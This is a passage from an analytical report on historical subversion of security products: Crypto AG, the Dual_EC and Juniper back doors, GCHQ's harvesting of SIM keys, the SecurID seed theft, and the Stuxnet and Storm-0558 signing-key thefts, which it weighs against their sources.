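The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, although several countries friendly to them did. The Washington Post attributed this to well-founded suspicion of the company's links to the West. That may be right, but both states also built their own cipher machines and would hardly have trusted any Western company with their secrets, so their absence doesn't show that they knew who owned the firm. Subverting a vendor works only against those who buy from it, and the percentages above describe countries that could not or did not make their own equipment. They don't measure how the United States fared against its two main rivals,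 except where those rivals' friends discussed them over a Crypto AG machine.

### Hans Bühler and the end of the company

In March 1992 Iranian authorities arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's top salesmen, on a visit to Tehran. They accused him of spying, bribery and illegal use of alcohol, but did not mention rigged machines. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably wanted someone to exchange for an Iranian prisoner in Switzerland. Bühler spent about nine months in custody. The BND paid his $1 million bail alone after the White House stopped the CIA from contributing half.

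Bühler came home traumatised and angry with his employer, which dismissed him in March 1993. He then told the press that the company built back doors into its machines for German and American intelligence. He was right, but he had no documents to prove it.

The affair alarmed the Germans, who already had doubts about the cost of the company, the risk of exposure and the spying on European partners. They agreed to sell in December 1993, and on 30 June 1994 the CIA became the sole owner. It carried on for another 24 years. By then, strong encryption was cheap and mostly done in software, so special machines mattered less. In 2018 managers bought the Swiss business, and a Swedish entrepreneur took over the international product line, perhaps without knowing about the CIA. After a cabinet meeting in December 2019, the Swiss economics ministry suspended his firm's general export licence, apparently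 to avoid bad press over the old company. By July 2020 his firm was about to lay off 83 of its 85 employees.

### The Swiss parliamentary findings

The Swiss parliament's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) is the best official confirmation of the story. For the report, the parliament's oversight committee questioned 32 current and former officials and obtained secret files that the intelligence service had kept in a converted army bunker. The committee had no doubt that the CIA history was authentic, though it found small mistakes in what the history said about Switzerland.

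The committee also found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that American and German agencies owned the company and that it exported weak machines. The service let this continue and collected technical details so that it could break the same machines itself, and later did so with American consent. The committee therefore held that the Swiss authorities share responsibility for what Crypto AG did. It considered the cooperation lawful but thought it wrong that no defence minister had heard about it before 2019. Experts disagreed on whether Switzerland had broken its neutrality, according to Swissinfo. Prosecutors eventually closed a separate criminal case and ordered the return of about 400 confiscated devices, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland closes investigation into CIA-linked encryption firm*.

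The committee also describes two earlier inquiries in which police in the vendor's own country failed to settle allegations against the company, despite having an inside witness and access to a suspect machine. In 1977 the company's former head of research told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned it and had weaknesses put into machines for export. Army specialists needed a machine that the company had sold abroad to test the claim, and they didn't get one until 1982. A year later they reported that they could neither prove nor rule out manipulation, although the circuit didn't match the description in the user documentation. In 1994 the police questioned Bühler and 20 others, only two of whom could report any manipulation. They traced the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital. The foreign intelligence service knew that foreign agencies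 were behind the firm but told the police it had no sign of this.

The committee found no case in which Crypto AG had sold weak machines to Swiss authorities, who could inspect the designs and even influence them. It concluded that the government should buy encryption only from domestic makers. But another Swiss company sold insecure equipment to the federal administration. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English summary with added notes, says that SRF identified it as Omnisec, whose customers included the Swiss intelligence services and the bank UBS. Even a buyer with a domestic supplier therefore needs people who can examine the design and recognise a weak one.

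### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded, killing at least twelve people, including two children, and injuring more than two thousand. The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, Gold Apollo. Officials first told The New York Times that Israel had hidden explosives in a Gold Apollo shipment before it reached Lebanon, which sounded like interdiction. Gold Apollo said that BAC Consulting, a company in Budapest, had made the pagers under licence. The newspaper then reported, citing intelligence officers, that BAC was an Israeli front and that Israel had made the pagers itself.

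One of these two accounts describes interdiction and the other describes vendor subversion. The difference is whether the attacker controls the company that makes or sells the product, regardless of the brand on it. In November 2024 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, acknowledged that he had approved the operation, but the manufacturing details still come from unnamed or disguised sources.

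Seals, couriers and decoy addresses can protect a shipment from interference, but they would not have helped here because the explosives were already inside the shipment. A brand also offers little protection if its owner licenses the name to a company it hardly knows. Compared with Crypto AG, a front company is quick to set up and needs no unwitting engineers, but it has no reputation of its own and has to rely on another company's.

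### Dual_EC and its two constants

An agency can weaken products without owning the vendors if it influences the standards they follow. In September 2013, newspapers reported from the Snowden documents that the NSA had a programme against encryption called Bullrun. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), one of its aims was to covertly introduce weaknesses into the standards that hardware and software developers follow. A leaked budget document described a related project, costing about $250 million a year, to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" the designs of commercial products. The published pages did not list the products.

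The best-known design suspected of being deliberately weakened is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards institute NIST approved in the mid-2000s. Devices use such generators to make their keys. The generator starts from a secret number called its state, and at each step it calculates an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, and so the keys made from them.

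Dual_EC uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. In simplified form, if the state is *s*, the generator publishes *s*Q as its output and uses *s*P as its next state, and neither value reveals *s*.

Now suppose that whoever chose the constants picked a secret number *d* and set P = *d*Q. That person can take the output and multiply it by *d*:

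*d* × (*s*Q) = *s* × (*d*Q) = *s*P

The result is the next state, so the holder of *d* can predict every later output. The real generator cuts a few bits off each output, so the holder has to do a little guessing. To everyone else, P and Q look like two unrelated points. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) notes that it may be impossible to detect a compromised generator by testing its output alone.

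Unlike Crypto AG's ciphers, this design was public. Researchers had doubts about it by 2005, and by 2007 specialists widely knew that the constants could hide a back door, according to *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025). NIST still kept the generator in its standard until 2014. The security company RSA had made it the default in a widely sold software library. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that included this choice. RSA denied ever having made a contract with the intention of weakening its products.

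The NSA very likely held *d*, but this has not been proven. *Applications of Certified Randomness* treats the leaked documents as confirmation, while *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* calls the back door "alleged". The mathematics shows that someone could have had the number. According to *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016), the newspapers described documents that referred specifically to a back door in Dual_EC, and NIST conceded that nobody had explained where the default points came from. But nobody has published *d*, and the NSA has never admitted to having it. Its research director said only that the agency's "failure to drop support" for the generator after 2007 was "regrettable", according to *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020).

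Accounts of how far Dual_EC spread also differ. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* describes it as the default for all encryption between 2006 and 2013, which is a great exaggeration. According to *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, products rarely used it. A weakened standard gives an agency a chance at many products at once, but each vendor still has to choose the weak option. Purchasing rules can push vendors towards it, because the US government requires certain devices to use one of the few generators that NIST has approved.

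Designers can avoid this suspicion by calculating their constants from a published starting value, using a method anyone can repeat, but many don't. The numbers behind DSA, a widely used method for digital signatures, can hide a comparable trapdoor, and those in use seldom come with the starting value that would rule it out. Random number generators built into chips are even harder to check. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* describes fears that a hardware back door might let Intel, and perhaps others, predict the output of the generator in its processors.

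### How someone re-keyed Juniper's version

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC in its NetScreen devices, which encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper generated its own constants instead of using the standard's defaults. If it did so honestly, the NSA's number would have been useless against NetScreen.

In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised changes in the source code. Someone had replaced its curve point. The altered code had gone out to customers in Juniper's own releases, and from 2012 it allowed the intruder to decrypt traffic just by listening to it, as *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* describes. The intruder presumably chose the new point so that they would know its hidden relation to the other constant. No one has publicly established who the intruder was.

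Juniper had a safeguard that should have prevented this. Its software was supposed to pass Dual_EC's output through a second generator, so that nobody would see the raw numbers. This kind of step, which cryptographers call an immunizer, makes a generator safe even against whoever holds its back door. But Checkoway and colleagues found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) that a programming error made the software skip the second generator. Juniper's first repair restored the company's own constant but left Dual_EC in place. In January 2016, Juniper announced that it would remove Dual_EC altogether.

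A back door like the one in Dual_EC is meant to serve only the holder of a secret number, *d*. Outsiders who know the whole design still can't use it without *d*, so it looks much safer for the agency's own side than a weak cipher. But the intruder at Juniper made the back door work with a new key by changing a constant, without having to discover anyone's secret number or write a new back door. Replacing the public key in a chip's root of trust would have the same effect, so a governed chip with a deliberate override for one government would be a risk to that government too.

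Crypto AG's weaknesses were even less exclusive, since anyone with enough skill could exploit them. Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged the weakened algorithms in a secret alliance called Maximator. During the Falklands War of 1982, the NSA refused to help the British with Argentina's ciphers, and the Dutch Navy showed the British how to break them instead. In 1978 specialists from Yugoslavia, which was not an ally, showed visitors from the company their own method for breaking one of its machines. The partners could also shut each other out. A BND officer claimed that after the Germans left, the Americans changed some of the algorithms so that the BND could no longer read them. According to the CIA's account, it went on sharing the results.

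### Suspicion and survival

People often object that schemes like these can't last, because too many people know or can guess. Crypto AG leaked again and again, and the operation still ran for decades:

| Year | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Italy and Egypt find that a cipher is weak | The company installs an improved version, which the NSA can still read |
| 1977 | The former head of research goes to the Swiss police | Army specialists can't settle the question |
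| 1979 | The Argentine Navy finds a weakness in a flagship model | Argentina accepts a repair that the NSA designed |
| 1982 | Argentina learns that its wartime messages were not secret | Widman blames old voice scramblers, and Argentina keeps buying |
| 1992–94 | Bühler's arrest and his accusations | The BND leaves and the CIA carries on |
| 1995 | The Baltimore Sun names an NSA mathematician who advised the company | The chief executive dismisses the claims as "pure invention" |

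Customers had suspicions but no proof, and the company always had an explanation and a new version ready. Safer suppliers were also hard to find. When Egypt lost patience, it turned to the Austrian firm Mils, which was also under BND control, according to the leaked documents. BND sources told Crypto Museum that Western services approached every new maker of cipher equipment and offered help with algorithms and export licences in return for products whose encrypted messages they could read. The Swiss firm Gretag refused, and the services responded with smear campaigns against its machines.

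The objection is still partly right, because the leaks damaged the operation. Peter Frutiger, the head of research who later went to the police, gave Syria a strong cipher in place of a weak one, and the NSA could no longer read its traffic. In 1979 another engineer found he could break the company's flagship model if he knew just 100 characters of a message, and the NSA had to replace a design it had expected to last 20 years. Each repair made the ciphers harder for the agencies to read. By the late 1980s the NSA also worried that academic researchers would spot the flaw in any weak cipher it could devise, and Iraq had begun to insist on domestic equipment.

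Crypto AG may not be typical, since a scheme that collapsed in its first year might never have become famous, and undiscovered schemes can't be compared with it. But it shows that such an operation can continue long after people become suspicious. Dual_EC's critics also had a published design and a clear mathematical argument, yet removing it from the standard took about seven years and the Snowden documents.

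## Theft of the secrets inside devices

Crypto AG's machines had weak ciphers, so an expert who studied one had at least some chance of noticing. Key theft doesn't require any flaw in the product. However well the chip protects its own copy of a secret key, the other copies are only as safe as the company computers and email accounts that hold them.

### Why a SIM card's key has to travel

A SIM card's key, Ki, exists in two places because the operator checks the card's answer by doing the same calculation itself. The operator therefore keeps the key of every card it has issued in a database called the Home Location Register. Phone operators rarely make SIM cards themselves, and instead buy them in bulk from specialised firms, of which Gemalto was the largest. These firms load the keys onto the cards, a step known as personalisation, and then have to send the operator a file with the keys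 for each batch. According to The Intercept, such files could go by courier but more often went by email or FTP, an old method of sending files over the internet. One file might contain hundreds of thousands of keys, since a single shipment from Gemalto's plant in Mexico to Deutsche Telekom in 2011 held 450,000 smart cards.

An eavesdropper with that file can do everything the cards can. The session key that encrypts a call depends only on Ki and the random challenge, which the network sends in the clear:

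session key = *f*(Ki, challenge)

The eavesdropper records the challenge and the encrypted call, looks up the Ki and computes the same session key. The function *f* is often standard, but some operators use their own, which the eavesdropper would also have to know. He transmits nothing that the operator could notice. Guessing the Ki would be hopeless, because it is a 128-bit value (The Register, 2015) with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

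Ki also stays the same for the life of the card. An agency that has recorded a year of someone's calls can therefore decrypt all of them once it gets Ki, even if it had no interest in that person when it recorded them. The main alternative to stealing keys is to jam the newer networks, so that phones fall back to the weaker second-generation (2G) system and connect to a fake base station. The other side could detect this.

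The companies had little reason to guard the keys against intelligence agencies, because eavesdropping with stolen keys didn't affect billing. The Intercept points out that engineers designed the SIM card to get billing right and prevent fraud, and that the secrecy of calls came to depend on it later.

### GCHQ's harvesting trials

The best evidence of large-scale key theft is *PCS Harvesting at Scale*, a top-secret report that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, completed on 27 April 2010. The Intercept published it in February 2015 with other documents from Edward Snowden. By the time of the report, one GCHQ team was already collecting keys on their way between card makers and operators as part of its core work.

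The team could do this without breaking into a company, because GCHQ had stored internet traffic intercepted from people and organisations on its target lists. Analysts searched this traffic for messages in which a Ki appeared close to an IMSI, the number that identifies a subscriber to the network. Some senders had used simple encryption that GCHQ could break, and a few had used none. The work was slow, because perhaps a few hundred of several thousand results would be useful. The best finds were lists of several hundred thousand keys, but many messages contained only a handful.

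GCHQ tested whether software could do the sorting in six trials, each on about two weeks of traffic, from the end of December 2009 to late March 2010. The first trial produced 7,802 keys matched to subscriber numbers. The fifth produced about 85,000, of which 84,874 came from one Somali operator, and the sixth produced only 473. The total was a little over 106,000, so about four-fifths came from that one operator. Somali providers were not on GCHQ's list of interest, and the analysts thought they would probably have missed the Somali batch searching by hand. GCHQ shared that batch with the NSA.

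These figures could be too high or too low. The software found encrypted keys as well as readable ones and left a different team to decrypt them, so the total may include some that GCHQ could not use at once. But the software also missed many keys. When analysts searched two weeks of traffic by hand for keys from one Afghan operator, they found 14 messages, only three of which the software also found. The software found nine others that the analysts had missed.

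Press accounts made the numbers sound larger and more intrusive. The Intercept wrote that the agencies harvested "millions of keys" in these three months. GCHQ's totals from all sources were much larger than the trial totals, but they included keys that partners had supplied and keys that GCHQ had generated itself. The Intercept also reported that GCHQ accessed the emails of 130 people in the first trial. In GCHQ's table, 130 is the number of email addresses that the software found in messages containing keys, not the number of accounts that somebody opened.

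The story also cites an NSA claim that by 2009 the agency could process between 12 and 22 million keys per second. At the lower rate, it could have processed the keys for Gemalto's yearly output of two billion SIM cards in under three minutes. The figure describes computing capacity, so it doesn't show how many SIM keys anyone stole.

The method mostly failed against two priority targets, the Pakistani operators Mobilink and Telenor. GCHQ already had a store of their keys from other sources, but the trials added almost nothing to it (the raw data list ten keys for PMCL, the company behind Mobilink). The analysts suggested that the operators might have started sending keys more securely, or that GCHQ might have been watching the wrong people. The Intercept quoted only the first explanation.

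### A few keys as seeds for many

GCHQ's analysts warned colleagues not to underestimate the value of a small number of keys, because "these can often be used as seeds to generate much larger batches". They also mentioned "Ki generation schemes" that produced far more keys than the automated searches could.

This should not be possible if the card maker chooses each key at random, because knowing some of the keys then reveals nothing about the others. The remark therefore suggests that some makers computed their keys with a formula. A maker might, for example, combine each card's serial number with a master secret, so that it can recompute any key without storing a list. Keys made with a strong formula don't reveal the master secret. But if the formula is weak, or the agency has learned part of the method elsewhere, a few genuine keys may be enough to work out the rest or to confirm a guess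 about it. The agency could then calculate the keys of cards whose files it had never intercepted.

GCHQ did not explain which makers' keys it could extend in this way, or how, so the account above is inferred from a few sentences. But its analysts wrote that this was "often" possible, and they valued the automated searches partly for supplying such seeds. If they were right, counting the keys that GCHQ intercepted would understate how many it had. A formula for making keys is also much more valuable to steal than a file of them, because it can expose cards that the maker has yet to produce.

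### Where the keys leaked

GCHQ also counted how often the email addresses of different kinds of organisation turned up in connection with keys. It had concentrated on SIM suppliers and network operators, and the result surprised it:

| Kind of organisation | Associations with key traffic | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware companies, such as Huawei and Ericsson | 743 | 43% |
| Network operators | 603 | 35% |
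| General email providers | 298 | 17% |
| SIM suppliers | 38 | 2% |
| Other or unknown | 37 | 2% |

Equipment makers apparently received SIM keys because they supplied and maintained the operators' systems. The highest-scoring address in the trials belonged to someone at Huawei whom GCHQ had not previously targeted. In the sample that the analysts searched by hand and by software, one message with 83 keys from an operator in Yemen concerned an inconsistency in a subscriber database, and the analysts labelled it "Huawei". Other messages dealt with new activations and replacement cards. An operator's staff and contractors evidently copy parts of its list of secret keys into everyday correspondence.

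GCHQ thought the low figure for SIM suppliers might be due to their growing use of strong encryption. Large suppliers had begun to use products such as PGP, a program for encrypting files and email, as standard when they exchanged keys with operators.

### What GCHQ took from Gemalto

The harvesting report is about a whole industry, and its main text never mentions Gemalto. The claim that GCHQ broke into the company comes mainly from one GCHQ slide, *CNE access to core mobile networks*. CNE stands for computer network exploitation, or hacking. According to the slide, GCHQ had "successfully implanted several machines" at Gemalto and believed it had the company's "entire network", and a team was "working the data".

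The same slide lists hacking operations against phone operators, with targets including billing servers, the computers of sales staff and network engineers, and authentication servers. The authentication servers were a source of SIM keys and of "OTA keys", which operators use to update cards over the air. Such keys could have helped an agency install SIM card implants like those in the NSA's catalog. This part of the slide describes theft from operators, which keep the keys for as long as the cards are in use. The Intercept mentions a similar case, in which Australia's signals intelligence agency took some 1.8 million keys from an Indonesian operator.

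Six days after the story, Gemalto replied with *Gemalto presents the findings of its investigations* (2015), in which it accepted that an operation by the NSA and GCHQ "probably happened". In June 2010, the company had noticed someone trying to spy on the office network at one of its French sites. In July, someone sent one of its customers, a mobile operator, fake emails that seemed to come from Gemalto addresses and had an attachment that could download malicious code. There were also several attempts to get into the computers of employees who dealt with customers. Gemalto said that the intruders reached only its office networks, where it did not keep SIM keys, and that the attacks "could not have resulted in a massive theft" of keys.

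Gemalto also said it had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve operators in the documents, including the Somali one. If so, the largest batch of keys in GCHQ's trials did not come from Gemalto, though some of the keys from the other eight operators may have.

Gemalto also claimed that only 2 per cent of the exchanges of keys, 38 out of 1,719, came from SIM suppliers, but GCHQ's table doesn't support this. The table scores addresses by how often they appeared alongside keys, and GCHQ warned that a high score did not necessarily mean more keys. An email with 80,000 keys in one block could score lower than one with a few keys scattered through it. Employees of SIM suppliers may also account for some of the 298 associations with general email providers. The table suggests that SIM suppliers were not the industry's largest source of leaks, but it doesn't show what share of the stolen keys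 came from them.

Gemalto also says in its defence that it had widely introduced a secure transfer system before 2010, so only "rare exceptions" could have led to theft. GCHQ's remarks about PGP support this, as does an episode reported by The Intercept. GCHQ noticed a Gemalto employee in Thailand sending PGP-encrypted files, and its analysts noted that he would be a good place to start if they wanted to expand the operation. They did not claim to have read the files. The encryption seems to have protected the files, although using it drew GCHQ's attention to him.

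It is unclear how much of Gemalto's network GCHQ had access to. GCHQ's internal wiki *DAPINO GAMMA CNE Presence and IPT keys* lists its aims as getting into the company's French headquarters and "core data repositories", and finding a way into one or more personalisation centres. The Intercept dates work of this kind to 2011. It dates the slide to 2010, but the Snowden Archive at York University in Canada lists the slide as GCHQ's *CNE access to core mobile networks* (2011). If the earlier date is right, GCHQ was still looking for a way into the core systems after it believed it had the whole network, and the slide was probably too optimistic. If the later date is right, the slide may record a success that followed the planning.

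GCHQ also seems to have been partly wrong about where Gemalto had personalisation centres. Its *Target Personalisation centres (non 5 eyes)* (2011) lists Japan, Colombia and Italy, where Gemalto says it had none at the time.

No published document gives a number of keys taken from Gemalto or identifies an operator whose keys came from there. The harvesting trials ended in March 2010, before the intrusions that Gemalto detected, and used traffic that GCHQ had intercepted elsewhere. The trial figures and the slide together therefore don't show that GCHQ took 106,000 keys, or millions, from inside the company. The slide and Gemalto's own records make it very likely that GCHQ got into some of the company's computers, but whether it reached the keys from there is unproven.

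Critics doubted that Gemalto could rule it out. In a follow-up, The Intercept (2015) reported that security experts thought six days was too short for a "thorough" investigation of what these agencies might have done five years earlier. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union said that Gemalto had learned of the operation from a journalist's phone call, which gave little reason to think it could detect such attackers. Gemalto had detected two serious intrusions in 2010, but couldn't tell who was behind them. Its assurance about the inner networks means only that it found no sign of a breach there, and a skilled intruder would try to leave none. Gemalto also had a strong commercial reason not to announce that its customers' cards were unsafe. The NSA declined to comment, and GCHQ replied only that its work followed a "strict legal and policy framework".

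### Whether 3G and 4G cards were safe

Gemalto told its customers that 3G and 4G cards "could not be affected" by such an attack. It reasoned that someone with the keys from these cards could not connect to the network, and so could not spy on communications.

The newer systems use much better encryption than 2G, and they require the network to prove to the phone that it knows the card's key. This check stops an ordinary fake base station, but not an eavesdropper, who doesn't need to connect to anything. The phone and the network still compute their session keys from the card's permanent key and values that the network sends over the air. As with 2G, someone who has the permanent key and records those values can compute the session keys too. The calculation may also involve a constant specific to the operator, but this is an obstacle only if the operator and the card maker keep the constant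 apart from the keys.

Specialists and GCHQ seem to have thought the newer keys were worth having. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told The Intercept that stolen keys would be "essential" for 3G and 4G because these systems, unlike 2G, offered few other ways in. GCHQ's report proposes extending the automated search to keys for UMTS, the main 3G system. The slide about operators' authentication servers lists "K's" as well as "Ki's", and K is the usual name for the permanent key in 3G and 4G cards.

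Gemalto was more credible about what GCHQ had been collecting. In the trials, GCHQ looked for keys to GSM, the main 2G system, which most operators in the countries concerned were still using. Gemalto added that such keys would have been of limited use, because most of the cards were prepaid and lasted only three to six months. But GCHQ was collecting new keys all the time, some of them from messages about cards that operators had just activated, so it did not depend on one old list. Even after a key stops working on the network, it still decrypts old recordings.

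### The SecurID seeds

In 2011 intruders stole secrets from the vendor of another widely used security device. RSA, the company that had made Dual_EC the default in one of its software libraries, also sold SecurID tokens. These were small tamper-resistant gadgets that displayed a new code, typically every minute. An employee logging in to a company network typed the code along with a personal PIN. Each token held a secret number called a seed and worked out the code from the seed and the time:

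code = *g*(seed, time)

The employer's server had a copy of the seed and did the same calculation. RSA supplied the seeds with the tokens and kept copies.

In March 2011 RSA announced that intruders had taken information related to its SecurID login tokens from its systems. It said the information would not allow a direct attack on its customers but could make the tokens less effective. About two months later attackers targeted the network of Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor, which said it had stopped the attack in time. In June RSA confirmed that the attackers had used information stolen in March, and it offered to replace many customers' tokens. Around 40 million tokens were in use. In 2012 the director of the NSA told a Senate committee that China was responsible for the theft.

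RSA did not publish exactly what the intruders took, but its offer to replace tokens on that scale suggests that their secrets were no longer safe. In 2021 Wired published interviews in which former RSA staff said that the intruders had stolen the seeds. The seeds had been on a closely guarded server, which was connected to the rest of the network so that RSA could fill orders. Any vendor's claim to have isolated its keys, including Gemalto's, has the same weakness, because if customers need copies, the vendor must have some way of getting them out.

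To log in with a stolen seed, an attacker still had to learn the user's PIN and find out which token belonged to that user. But the token was meant to protect the company when an attacker already had someone's password or PIN, and the theft of the seeds removed that protection.

Customers could not change the secret inside a token, so the only real fix was to replace the token. The same is true of SIM cards. Both are cheap to replace, but replacing an AI accelerator because someone has copied the permanent key in its fuses would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

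### Keys that never leave the device

SIM cards and SecurID tokens relied on a secret that at least two parties had to know. A device can avoid sharing a secret by generating its own key pair and letting only the public key leave the chip. The vendor and the verifier can then store the public keys on ordinary computers and email them to each other, because an agency that intercepts them cannot use them to impersonate a device.

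The security keys that many people now use to log in to websites work this way. The device creates a separate key pair for each site, and the site stores only the public half. Someone who breaks into the site, or into the company that made the device, finds no list of seeds.

If a chip generates its own keys, their security depends on the chip's generator. In 2017 researchers found that a software library in widely used chips from the German manufacturer Infineon created key pairs with a hidden pattern. With enough computing power, anyone could work out the private key from the public one, so this was a class break even though nobody had stolen any keys. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about three-quarters of a million identity cards.

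Customers also can't easily tell whether a key was generated inside the chip. Estonia required Gemalto, which supplied its identity cards, to have the cards generate their own keys. In 2018 the Estonian police sued Gemalto, alleging that it had generated some of the keys outside the cards, and the two sides later settled. Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, found several cases where different people's cards contained the same private key. Two chips with working random number generators would practically never produce the same key, so the duplicates were strong evidence that the keys had been generated outside the cards. Without such duplicates, the public certificates might have contained no sign of this.

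If a shared secret is unavoidable, the vendor can at least choose each key at random, so that no formula can recreate it, and delete its own copy once the customer has confirmed receipt. RSA's customers would have been much safer if RSA had kept no seeds. Gemalto recommended encrypting keys in storage and in transit, and GCHQ's difficulties with PGP suggest that this helps. But encryption does not remove the operator's copy, which a server must be able to use every time a phone connects.

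Key pairs still leave the vendor with something worth stealing, the signing key behind the certificates.

### Forward secrecy

Even a well-protected key may eventually leak. Forward secrecy, which web browsers have used for years, limits the damage when that happens. The two sides of a connection create a fresh secret for each session and destroy it afterwards, so someone who later steals the permanent key still can't decrypt recordings of earlier sessions.

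The usual method is the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Both sides know a public number *g*. The phone picks a random number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ, and the network picks a random *b* and sends *g*ᵇ. (The arithmetic is of a special kind in which it is infeasible to work back from *g*ᵃ to *a*.) Each side raises what it received to the power of its own secret number, and both arrive at the same result:

(*g*ᵇ)ᵃ = (*g*ᵃ)ᵇ = *g*ᵃᵇ

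They make the session key from *g*ᵃᵇ and then erase *a* and *b*. They use the permanent key only to prove who sent each message. An eavesdropper who recorded the exchange has *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ, but he can't compute *g*ᵃᵇ from them, even with the permanent key. In the SIM system, by contrast, he can compute the session key from the permanent key and the recorded challenge.

The Intercept noted in 2015 that mobile networks did not offer forward secrecy. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has since published an optional extension that adds forward secrecy to one of the methods phones use to authenticate themselves. One stated reason for the extension is attacks on SIM card makers.

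With forward secrecy, someone who wants to use a stolen permanent key to read messages has to get between the two parties while they are talking and pose as each to the other, and must do this again for each session. An intelligence agency can do this, but it takes more effort than listening and gives the victim a chance to notice. The agency could no longer record everyone's traffic and choose later whose to decrypt.

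Forward secrecy protects past conversations, but it does not stop a thief from impersonating a device with its stolen key. If the device uses that key to sign statements, such as reports of where a chip is or what software it runs, the thief can sign false ones for as long as anyone accepts the key.

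## Theft and misuse of signing keys

The key from a SIM card lets a thief pose only as that card, but a vendor's signing key lets him pose as the vendor, and every device that trusts the key will accept what he signs. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry into one such theft, calls signing keys the "crown jewels" of a cloud company.

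A thief who has a signing key still has to get his signed code onto the target's device, for instance by breaking into its network, taking over an update server or intercepting a shipment. An owner who wants to lift a limit on his own device can skip this step, because he can install any code the device accepts.

An attacker can copy a vendor's signing key and use it to sign code on their own computer. They can also slip code into the vendor's systems without taking the key, so that the vendor signs it unknowingly. A government may be able to order the vendor to sign. Replacing the key helps only if it was copied. An intruder who tricked the vendor into signing once can do it again after the key is replaced, and a vendor under government orders will sign with the new key too.

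### Stuxnet's two certificates

In June 2010 a security firm in Belarus found Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially admitted to it. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) lists among its parts code that modifies the controllers of industrial machines and a rootkit that hides the worm on an infected Windows computer.

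The rootkit relied on drivers, small programs that run in the core of Windows and can control nearly everything on the computer. Hardware companies usually write and sign drivers. A certificate authority, in this case VeriSign, vouches that the signing key belongs to the company, and Windows trusts the authority. The first signed drivers that researchers found had valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese maker of sound and network chips. On 17 July 2010 the security firm ESET identified another driver, with a signature from JMicron, also of Taiwan (*Win32/Stuxnet signed binaries*, 2010).

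Neither company had any evident connection with Natanz, and the computers there did not need to contain either company's products. Windows accepts drivers signed by many companies, so the attackers could use any of those companies' keys. A stolen signing key can work against any device that accepts it, even if the device's owner never bought anything from the vendor.

Stuxnet could run without a signature. According to a table by the Russian security firm Kaspersky, the first version, from 2009, had an unsigned driver, and the Realtek signatures date from 25 January 2010. The attackers probably added signatures to avoid warnings and suspicion. The driver signed with JMicron's key dates from 14 July 2010, a few weeks after the worm's discovery, so the attackers seem to have had a second key in reserve. But Kaspersky only presumed that this driver belonged to Stuxnet, and had detected it only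 twice, once in Russia and once in Ukraine.

Nobody has publicly shown how the attackers got the signatures. ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010) reported that JMicron used the same certificate for its own drivers, so an impostor had not obtained it in the company's name. ESET concluded that somebody had stolen it. Kaspersky described two explanations then under discussion, a trojan (malware disguised as something harmless) and an insider. JMicron and Realtek both have offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, which invites speculation about a physical break-in but doesn't prove one. Nobody can tell from the signatures alone whether someone copied the keys or signed the drivers on the companies' own machines.

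VeriSign revoked both certificates, but Kaspersky warned readers that this would not protect them, because Windows would still load the attackers' existing drivers without alerting the user. Revocation would only stop the attackers from signing more. A stricter rule would have made Windows also reject genuine drivers that the two companies had signed with the same keys.

The attackers may have kept using stolen keys. In 2011 researchers found Duqu, a spying program that shares code with Stuxnet. One of its drivers had a signature from a third Taiwanese company, C-Media, probably made with another stolen key.

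### Storm-0558 and the key from 2016

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key against Microsoft's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board says that the group is affiliated with the Chinese government and engages in espionage, and that Google has linked the group to the 2011 theft of RSA's SecurID secrets. China denied involvement.

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider's login system issues a token, a short signed statement of who the user is. The mail server checks the signature and opens that user's mailbox. With the signing key, Storm-0558 could forge tokens in anyone's name and didn't need its victims' passwords.

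The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced these keys by hand, and that year they stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to the manual process. They had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. Microsoft had also begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one list without properly updating the software that was supposed to distinguish them, so some applications, including email, accepted a consumer key for business accounts. Because of both failures, an old consumer key could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

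The intruders used this power selectively. Microsoft counted 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The intrusion may have begun before mid-May, the earliest known date, but the logs normally went back only 30 days.

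The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid for a premium licence that recorded each access to a mailbox, and an alarm written by its staff went off in mid-June. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised a device, and took about ten days to discover that they were signing with its key.

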